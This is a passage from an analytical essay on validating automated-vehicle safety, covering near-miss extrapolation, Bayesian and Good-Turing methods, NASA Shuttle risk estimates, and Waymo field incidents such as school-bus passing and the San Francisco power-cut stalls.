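Smaller records show much less. According to Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of results for its supervised driving system, an engineering fleet drove over 793,000 miles in eight European countries without a collision due to the system's performance. At 95% confidence, this shows a collision rate below one per 265,000 miles, or about 425,000 km. A system with one collision per 3.85 million km would have a 72% chance of driving that far without a collision, and a system with four times that collision rate would have a 27% chance. The record also covers the system and its supervising driver together, and somebody had to judge which collisions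 were due to the system.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A team can reduce the driving it needs by learning from near misses, which are much more common than collisions. Engineers can use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, to estimate how often a quantity will exceed a level it has not yet reached, such as how often the sea will rise above a wall of a given height. *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Åsljung, 2022) adapts the theory to cars.

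The team first needs a measure of how close the car comes to a collision. One is the brake threat number, the braking needed to avoid a collision divided by the hardest braking the car can achieve. At 1, braking can only just prevent the collision. The team picks a threshold u and keeps only the peaks above it. For a high enough threshold, the theory predicts that the peaks approximately follow

P(X > x | X > u) = (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

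where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape of the tail. The team estimates both from the peaks, calculates the probability that a peak exceeds 1, and multiplies it by the number of peaks per kilometre.

Suppose a car has 200 peaks above 0.5 in 250,000 km, and σ is 0.08. The forecast then depends on ξ as follows:

| Shape ξ | Expected peaks above 1 in 250,000 km | One collision per |
|---|---|---|
| **−0.2** | 0 | No collisions ever |
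| **−0.1** | 0.011 | 23 million km |
| **0** | 0.39 | 650,000 km |
| **0.1** | 1.6 | 160,000 km |

With 200 peaks, the standard error of ξ is about 0.07, so the data may not be enough to tell one row from the next. A lower threshold would give more peaks, but many would come from ordinary braking, which may follow a different pattern from emergencies.

Åsljung tested the method on human drivers, whose collision rate is known. Estimates based on the brake threat number were more credible than those based on a measure of closeness to the collision itself. Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson, in *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, used 250,000 km of driving and found the estimates reasonable compared with statistics on rear-end crashes. However, the curve could be fitted in two ways, and fitting it to only the few most extreme events made the drivers look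 significantly better than average. Åsljung's explanation, that they were trained test drivers, is plausible, but a company assessing its own car would have to choose between the two fits without a known collision rate to check them against.

The method has since moved closer to practical use. In *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis*, Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues (2026) choose the threshold by optimisation and estimate the mean time between failures from Volvo Cars field data. The review *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes a study by Anis and others that estimated crash risk on main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles from automated vehicles' sensor data.

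All of these forecasts assume that collisions are more extreme versions of the near misses in the data. This is reasonable when a car follows another too closely, but it fails when the car does not detect a pedestrian at all, because its calculated threat number stays at zero however narrowly it misses the person. A separate sensor would record the near miss only if that sensor or the people reviewing its data recognised the pedestrian. For omissions that affect every sensor, the method may give a low forecast because nothing appears in the data.

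### Starting from prior confidence

A company already knows something about its car before road tests begin. Conservative Bayesian inference uses this knowledge without requiring a complete probability distribution. Popov (2025) describes and criticises the method in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*.

The assessors state their confidence θ that the collision rate is no higher than some ambitious goal ε. Many distributions agree with that statement, and the method uses the least favourable one. If the team wants to show that the rate is no higher than a less strict limit p, and the car has no collisions in N kilometres, the least favourable distribution has only two points. A probability of θ lies at exactly ε, and the rest lies just above p. The confidence after the test is then

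θe^(−εN) / (θe^(−εN) + (1 − θ)e^(−pN))

If the limit p is one collision per 3.85 million km and the goal ε is a tenth of that rate, assessors who start with 90% confidence in the goal reach 95% confidence in the limit after 3.2 million km without a collision. With a starting confidence of 50% they need 12.6 million km, and with 10% they need 22 million km. The zero-collision bound required 11.6 million km, so the saving in the 90% case comes entirely from the initial confidence, which someone has to justify.

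Betschinske and colleagues find no standard way to forecast the remaining unknowns from expert knowledge or earlier vehicles. Even a small change to the software can alter a vehicle's behaviour, so a good record for last year's car may not justify much confidence in this year's. A team that overlooked a kind of road user may also start with too much confidence, because its simulations did not include that road user either.

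Popov objects that the method treats all miles alike, although a mile of quiet motorway carries less risk than a mile in a city. Popov gives an example with five driving conditions and a separate estimate for each. Before the test, the most dangerous condition is expected to make up 10% of the driving. Five cars then drive 500 miles without an accident, including 127 miles in that condition.

After this clean record, Popov's calculation gives a higher expected accident rate than before, while a calculation that ignores conditions gives a lower one. The expected rate in the worst condition falls from 6.6 to 4.7 per 1,000 miles, but that condition's expected share of future driving rises from 10% to 23%, so the expected rate over all conditions rises from 2.29 to 2.45. If the expected mix of conditions had stayed the same, the overall rate would have fallen to 1.95.

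The rates are deliberately unrealistic, and the result depends on treating the test miles as evidence of where customers will drive. If the company chose difficult roads on purpose, it should not update the mixture in this way. But the example shows that a method can be conservative about the accident rate and still give an optimistic forecast, because the assumption about future roads is not part of the calculation. *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a keynote talk (Popov, 2026), also covers models based on road hazards and on imperfect perception and safety monitors.

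### Other ways to shorten the test

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed further methods, including the use of redundancy that BMW's framework relies on. Each replaces some driving with an assumption:

| Method | Why it needs less driving | What the team has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| **Count dangerous behaviour instead of harm** | A car brakes without reason more often than it causes a crash by doing so. | The share of such events that end in a crash is known. |
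| **Count earlier steps in the chain** | The software predicts collisions wrongly more often than it brakes for them. | The link between the two is the same in the new system as in the data used to estimate it. |
| **Choose difficult routes** | More goes wrong per kilometre, and the team then corrects for the unusual route. | The team knows how common each condition is in normal use and which conditions cause the failures. |
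| **Replay old recordings** | New software can process drives that have already taken place. | The sensors are unchanged, or the team can convert the data reliably. |
| **Test selected scenarios** | The team skips uneventful driving. | The scenarios cover everything relevant, and their frequencies are known. |

The first of these can greatly reduce the test driving needed. Suppose another car is close behind in one in ten cases of needless braking, and its driver cannot avoid a crash in one in five of those cases. One needless braking in 50 then causes a crash, so a limit of one crash per 3.85 million km becomes a limit of one needless braking per 77,000 km. The team can show in 231,000 km of driving that the car meets this limit. But if the car brakes needlessly mainly in dense traffic, another car will be close behind in far more than one in ten cases, and the new limit will be too lenient.

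Betschinske and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is broadly accepted or can fully replace road tests. They found no agreed threshold for how much of the road a set of scenarios must cover. They do the calculation separately for each dangerous behaviour identified in the hazard analysis. A behaviour missing from that analysis has no target and no test, so these savings apply least where ontological uncertainty is greatest.

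### Estimating how much is still unseen

The methods so far estimate how often collisions or known kinds of failure will occur. Good–Turing estimation addresses the unknown kinds more directly. Alan Turing devised it during codebreaking work in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. It estimates the probability that the next observation will be of a type that nobody has yet observed:

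P(new type) ≈ N₁/n

Here n is the number of observations and N₁ is the number of types that occurred exactly once.

Suppose reviewers note 10,000 objects and events on test drives and sort them into types, and 40 of the types occur only once. The estimated chance that the next observation will be of a new type is then 40/10,000, or 0.4%. An observation picked at random from the 10,000 has a 0.4% chance of being the only one of its type, in which case it would have been new if it had come last. The next observation should have about the same chance of being new if it comes from the same source.

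About four of the next 1,000 observations should therefore be of types not seen so far. The standard error of the 0.4% estimate is roughly √(N₁ + 2N₂)/n, where N₂ is the number of types that occurred exactly twice. With 15 such types it is 0.08 percentage points, so the estimate is fairly precise. By the zero-event bound, a type that makes up more than 3 in 10,000 observations would very probably have appeared already, so the missing 0.4% must consist of a dozen types or more.

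This estimate forecasts something the team's model lacks without describing it, but it is valid only while conditions stay stable. If the team collected its data in summer, the estimate does not apply to the first snowfall, and an estimate made before electric scooters came onto the market could not have accounted for them.

The reviewers also have to recognise new types. If they record an unfamiliar scooter as a bicycle, N₁ does not rise. N₁ also depends on how finely they sort. Reviewers who distinguish scooters with windscreens, scooters with trailers and scooters carrying two people will find more types that occur once than reviewers who write "scooter" for all of them. A company can get a low estimate by using broad categories, so it should fix the sorting rules before it collects the data.

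The estimate also doesn't measure severity. The missing 0.4% might be oddly shaped trailers that the car would avoid anyway, or it might include a child lying in the road. A separate estimate for dangerous types is possible in principle, but it needs many more observations because such types are rarer.

### Why the tail matters

Counting types can reveal something that a count of failures cannot. Imagine two fleets that each meet one dangerous surprise per million kilometres. The first fleet's surprises come from 10 types and the second's from 10,000, all equally common within each fleet. Both fleets drive 30 million km, and their engineers permanently fix every type they encounter:

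| | 10 types | 10,000 types |
|---|---|---|
| **Surprises in 30 million km** | About 30 | About 30 |
| **Types seen exactly once** | 1 or 2 | About 30 |
| **Good–Turing estimate: share of surprises from unseen types** | 5% | Nearly 100% |
| **Rate after the fixes** | One per 20 million km | Still about one per million km |

Both fleets have the same failure rate before the fixes, but only the first improves. Koopman has warned that surprises on the road may have such a heavy tail, so a company could fix one fault after another and hardly reduce the total. Almost every surprise the second fleet's developers record is the first of its type, so the Good–Turing estimate would give them an early warning that they would not get from the failure count alone.

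### What NASA had underestimated

A company could add a margin to its calculated risk to cover what it has overlooked, but it needs some idea of how large that margin should be. NASA has studied such overlooked risks for spacecraft and calls them "unknown and underappreciated" risks. They include accident causes that analysts left out and causes to which they gave too low a probability.

Before the Challenger accident in 1986, NASA managers put the probability of losing a Space Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 flights, while engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Near the end of the programme, analysts used what they had learned over 30 years to recalculate the risk on the early flights as about 1 in 10, compared with about 1 in 90 for the last flights. The engineers had therefore been too optimistic by a factor of about 10, and the managers by a factor of about 10,000.

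The later figure is also a calculation, and the flight record is only weak evidence for it. Challenger was lost on the 25th flight. At a risk of 1 in 10 per flight, the chance of losing at most one Shuttle in 25 flights would be 27%, so the record is compatible with that figure. It is just as compatible with the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, which gives a 22% chance of at least one loss. Only the managers' estimate is clearly wrong, since it puts that chance at 1 in 4,000.

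The reconstruction also suggested that the risk barely changed over the first 25 flights, as engineers learned little from successful flights about dangers they were not looking for. It fell markedly after the losses of Challenger and Columbia, when engineers corrected the causes that the accidents had exposed.

NASA's guidance has since recommended that programmes allow for such risks when they compare a calculated risk with a requirement. A carmaker cannot simply copy the factor of 10, because the Shuttle was a new kind of vehicle that flew 135 times, whereas a car company can observe millions of kilometres of driving and change its software quickly. But if car companies underestimated their risks as badly as the Shuttle's engineers may have, a safety factor of two or three would seem too small for a first release.

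### Should a doubtful estimate count?

Sceptics have good reasons to distrust any estimate of the remaining unknowns. If very rare types cause most of the harm, few of them will appear in a test before release. Traffic changes, so even a perfect estimate goes out of date. Reviewers may also fail to recognise a new type, which is a practical case of Fauriat's argument about frames.

Defenders of forecasting can reply that the company has to decide whether to release the system anyway. Leaving unlisted hazards out of the calculation in effect gives them a probability of zero, which is worse than a rough estimate. Good–Turing estimation also addresses part of the first objection, because it gives a high estimate when most of the types seen so far are rare. It does not correct for changing traffic or unrecognised types, both of which make the estimate too low.

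These errors mostly make the estimate too low, so a high estimate deserves more trust than a low one, and forecasting seems more useful for stopping a release than for justifying it. If a tenth of the dangerous events on test drives are still of new types, the company has a strong reason to wait. If the share is one in 10,000, the company has one less reason to wait, but it still needs the margins and safeguards that do not depend on the estimate.

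A public record of forecasts would show whether this judgement is too harsh. Before each release, a company would file its rules for classifying events and a 90% range for the number of new event types per million kilometres. Outside reviewers would later classify a sample of the raw recordings by the same rules and note any events the rules had put in the wrong category.

Of 20 such ranges, about 18 should contain the result. If 15 or fewer did, the companies would probably be overconfident, since well-calibrated ranges would do that badly less than 5% of the time. The forecasts should also be more accurate than guessing that the next year will bring as many new types as the last one. Injury forecasts would be tested against the same accident records as a safety factor. If the harm from unlisted causes was rarely more than three times what companies had allowed for, a larger margin could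 cover it. If it was sometimes 10 or 100 times as much, as the Shuttle's risk may have been, no affordable margin would be enough and the sceptics would be right.

Companies could begin by using the first year of a fleet's existing recordings to make a forecast and comparing it with the second year, provided the forecasters had not seen the second year's data. This would test forecasts of new types of event within a few months. Testing forecasts of serious injuries would take much longer, because even a large fleet has few such injuries.

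## Does experience in use remove what analysis missed?

After release, a company can learn from what its cars encounter on the road and modify the cars accordingly. Gansch and Adee consider this kind of removal better suited to ontological uncertainty than tolerance is, because it can add knowledge the designers lacked. The best-documented examples come from Waymo, whose driverless taxis ran in 15 US cities in November 2026 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

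### From a surprise to a changed car

Suppose a car brakes late for an electric scooter with a windscreen, a vehicle that the pedestrian detector's developers left off their list of road users. The car saves its sensor data from the seconds around the braking. An analyst watches the recording and finds that the detector reported a bicycle, then nothing. The team adds the scooter to the list, labels images of it, retrains the network and tests the new version on old and new recordings. The team also has to revise the assurance argument, in which it had claimed that the list was complete enough.

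All of this depends on the late braking. If the car had passed the scooter with 10 cm to spare without braking, it would have saved no data, and the developers would have learned nothing.

ISO 21448 requires field monitoring, and ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidelines for tracking the performance of learned components throughout the system's life. Nolte and colleagues argue that any evidence of an underestimated risk must lead to a new evaluation and an update, and that in severe cases the company should ground the fleet until it has dealt with the problem.

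Deciding what to measure is harder. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for its AI components, but existing standards do not explain how to do this at Level 3 and above. Without those error rates, a team may find that its detector now misses 2 people in 1,000 instead of 1, but not know whether the car is still safe enough.

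The team must also decide how large a change should trigger an investigation. Suppose a fleet normally averages two events of some kind per week, and the team investigates any week with six or more. Chance alone would cause a false alarm about once in 60 weeks. If the true rate tripled, the team would have an 80% chance of noticing within two weeks. A higher limit would cause fewer false alarms but delay the detection of a real change. The rule works only for events that the team already counts, so somebody has to recognise the first event of a new kind.

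### What operators have to report

Standards are not laws, but product law typically expects companies to follow the state of the art, which standards help define. In the United States, operators' main binding federal duties are to report certain crashes to NHTSA and to file a recall report when they find a safety defect. After a Waymo car struck a child near a school in January 2026, the mandatory crash report prompted an investigation (NHTSA, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026).

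A car that breaks a traffic rule without hitting anything may not trigger such a report. NHTSA's first investigation of Waymo cars passing school buses followed a video from Atlanta, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

California also requires operators to report every stop of at least two minutes in which a driverless car cannot proceed without outside help. But Waymo claims confidentiality for its regular reports, so the cities where the cars stop cannot see the details.

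### Passing stopped school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals. Waymo's software included this rule. It also included features that keep the car from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. While waiting for a school bus, a car with this software sometimes concluded that it was in the way, and it drove on. Waymo describes the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which supplies most of these dates:

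| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| **20 August 2025** | Waymo releases the software, which reaches most of the fleet in mid-September. |
| **22 September** | A car slows to 8 km/h for a school bus and then passes it. This is the first known event. |
| **17 October** | NHTSA opens an investigation. |
| **30 October** | Waymo decides to issue a correction outside its normal release schedule. |
| **5–17 November** | Waymo updates all 3,067 affected cars. |
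| **10 December** | Waymo files a recall. |
| **6 November 2026** | NHTSA opens a new inquiry into whether the correction was adequate. |

Waymo's field monitoring caught the event of 22 September, but the company only later recognised it as the first of its kind. Engineers found the cause in October, while analysing a rise in the number of cars passing school buses. The last car received the correction 56 days after the first known event. NHTSA put the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week, so the cars covered roughly 16 million miles (26 million km) in those 56 days.

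The developers had accounted for every type of road user involved, but their model lacked an interaction between two rules and a new prediction method. The correction gives waiting for the bus priority over clearing the way. Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025, a month before the release that caused the problem, so that record contained no evidence about it.

Incidents continued after the correction. The Austin school district said that a car passed a bus on 1 December, as reported in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote worker to say whether the bus had active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*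 (2026) notes that five other vehicles passed that bus. Cars with the recalled software had driven on because the software misjudged whether they were in the way, but this car drove on because of the worker's error. The correction may therefore have worked as intended without preventing the same violation from a different cause.

NHTSA said when it opened the new inquiry that most of the incidents identified in its first investigation had happened after the update. This proves that the violations continued, but not that they became more frequent. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished the update, and the new inquiry opened 50 weeks later. If NHTSA's count covers that whole period and 60% of the incidents came after the update, the weekly rate fell by about 73%. A proper comparison would also have to account for school holidays and changes in fleet size,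 but outsiders cannot make one because NHTSA is keeping the total confidential. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

### Stalling at dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had foreseen dark traffic lights and designed its cars to treat them as four-way stops. In some cases, however, a car would send remote staff a request to confirm that it could proceed, and wait for an answer. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but the requests came in faster than staff could answer them.

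Once requests arrive faster than staff can answer them, delays build up quickly. If staff can answer 20 requests a minute and 15 arrive, nobody waits long. If 30 arrive, the backlog grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait another 15 minutes.

The model of the fleet and its support staff omitted a common cause, a single power cut that made many cars need help at once. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment, and the arrangement had worked in smaller outages. Waymo said afterwards that it was adapting the requests to its current scale. As with the electric scooters in Adee's thesis, a once adequate model had become inadequate as conditions changed, but here the company's own growth was part of the change.

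Waymo (2026) told California's utilities commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, though not all of them at dark lights. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Requests rose sharply at about 5 pm, and Waymo suspended its ride service at 5:55 pm.

As in Tempe, some people in the city knew about part of the problem before it became serious. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that during an earlier emergency, on 8 June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on calls to Waymo's hotline without getting an effective response. It also reports that during the power cut, dispatchers made 31 calls to the same hotline, including one of 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm had to move a Waymo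 car that was blocking traffic, and another Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Waymo called the power cut a novel challenge, while the city argues that power cuts and earthquakes are certain to happen and that operators should plan for them.

By 30 January 2026, 41 days after the power cut, Waymo had set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. It could also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there asked for confirmation less often. Only another large power cut or a realistic exercise, not ordinary driving, could show whether these measures are enough.

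The correction, marking a blackout, also covers only one way for a fleet to get stuck. It would not have helped the Waymo cars stranded in San Francisco on 4 July 2026. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display and that some ran out of power.

### Who bears the cost of discovery?

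Critics can object that removal during use makes the public part of an experiment. The person waiting for the delayed ambulance had not agreed to take part in exposing a gap in Waymo's planning. The school-bus events did less harm. Waymo reports no collisions from the fault and says its cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing a bus. If so, tolerance limited the danger while the company was learning, and removal and tolerance can work together.

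Companies can also limit the harm by widening the domain in stages. Waymo begins with closed-course trials and then gradually expands its tests on public roads. A company can release software in the same way, but a small trial mainly finds frequent problems. The school-bus fault led to 12 known citations in about seven weeks, or one per 1.2 million miles. If Waymo had given the August software to 5% of its fleet for two weeks, those cars would have driven about 200,000 miles and had only a 15% chance of receiving a citation. If there were ten events for every citation, the chance of at least one event in the trial would have been about 80%. A staged release is therefore much more useful if the company looks for every violation instead of relying on police citations.

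The August release also supports the objection that updates create new uncertainty. Waymo changed how its software predicted other road users, and the cars began to make mistakes around school buses. Passing a school-bus test in July would have been weak evidence of how the fleet would behave in September. Companies can rerun old tests on new software, but they have to test behaviour that seems unrelated to the change. They are also under pressure to release corrections quickly. Waymo began installing this one six days after deciding to issue it, and reports that it validated the software first.

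A regulator can protect construction workers by restricting automated cars before anyone has found the cause of a fault. On 18 May 2026 Waymo cars drove into active construction zones on freeways. Restrictions and corrections followed, but the corrections did not hold, and in November three more cars entered a closed section of a freeway near Burlingame. California's Department of Motor Vehicles had barred Waymo from the state's freeways by 11 November, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). The ban will last until the company demonstrates an effective correction.

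Such a restriction can be narrow. The Austin school district had asked Waymo to stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off times. The company refused because it believed its software changes were sufficient, as Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports. Given the incidents that followed, a pause of a few hours each school day would have been safer. Waymo did restrict its service in another case after it found that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads. According to NHTSA, it had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by 20 April 2026, while still developing a full remedy.

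Stopping can also cause trouble. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes a Waymo car that stopped in front of water spouting from manholes during a San Francisco flood in November 2026, blocking one of the few passable lanes. Avoiding the water was sensible, but judging a correction only by how many cars drive into floods would miss the obstruction.

Near misses that nobody records are a harder problem. San Francisco identified 42 incidents involving automated vehicles on the day of the power cut, compared with six on the previous Saturday, but believes it missed many because its staff were busy with the emergency. The city wants operators to disclose the number, duration and location of stoppages. With this data, it could plan routes for emergency vehicles, and other companies could test their own cars for the same weaknesses. Waymo replies that stoppage counts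 need expert review because they include cars that were waiting in traffic. That is a better reason to publish the cause of each stop along with the count than to withhold the data. But shared reports would leave out events that the car did not detect and no witness noticed.

### Do new kinds of surprise become rarer?

These cases cannot show whether experience makes surprises rarer overall, because they are known for having gone wrong. A falling crash rate would not show this either, since new kinds of event might still appear as often as before.

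Operators could publish the number of new kinds of event per million miles, using fixed rules for what counts as new. They would need separate figures for streets they have served for more than a year and for areas they have just added, because new kinds of event in the added areas could hide progress on the older streets. If operators recorded 40 new kinds on the older streets in one period and 20 over the same distance in the next, the fall would probably be real, whereas a fall from 4 to 2 could easily be chance.

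The figures should also be broken down by software release. If new kinds of event became rarer on old streets but jumped after each update, the updates would be creating many of them. The operator would also have to review the same share of ordinary driving each year, because reviewing more would uncover more new kinds of event and make the operator seem to be learning less.

Each correction should have its own record of the date of the first known event, the miles driven before the correction was complete, and any recurrence. For school buses, the useful rate is violations per encounter with a stopped bus, before and after the update, with the causes listed separately. The comparison would show whether the remaining violations come from the fault that Waymo corrected or from other causes, such as the remote worker's wrong answer. NHTSA and Waymo may already hold most of the data needed.
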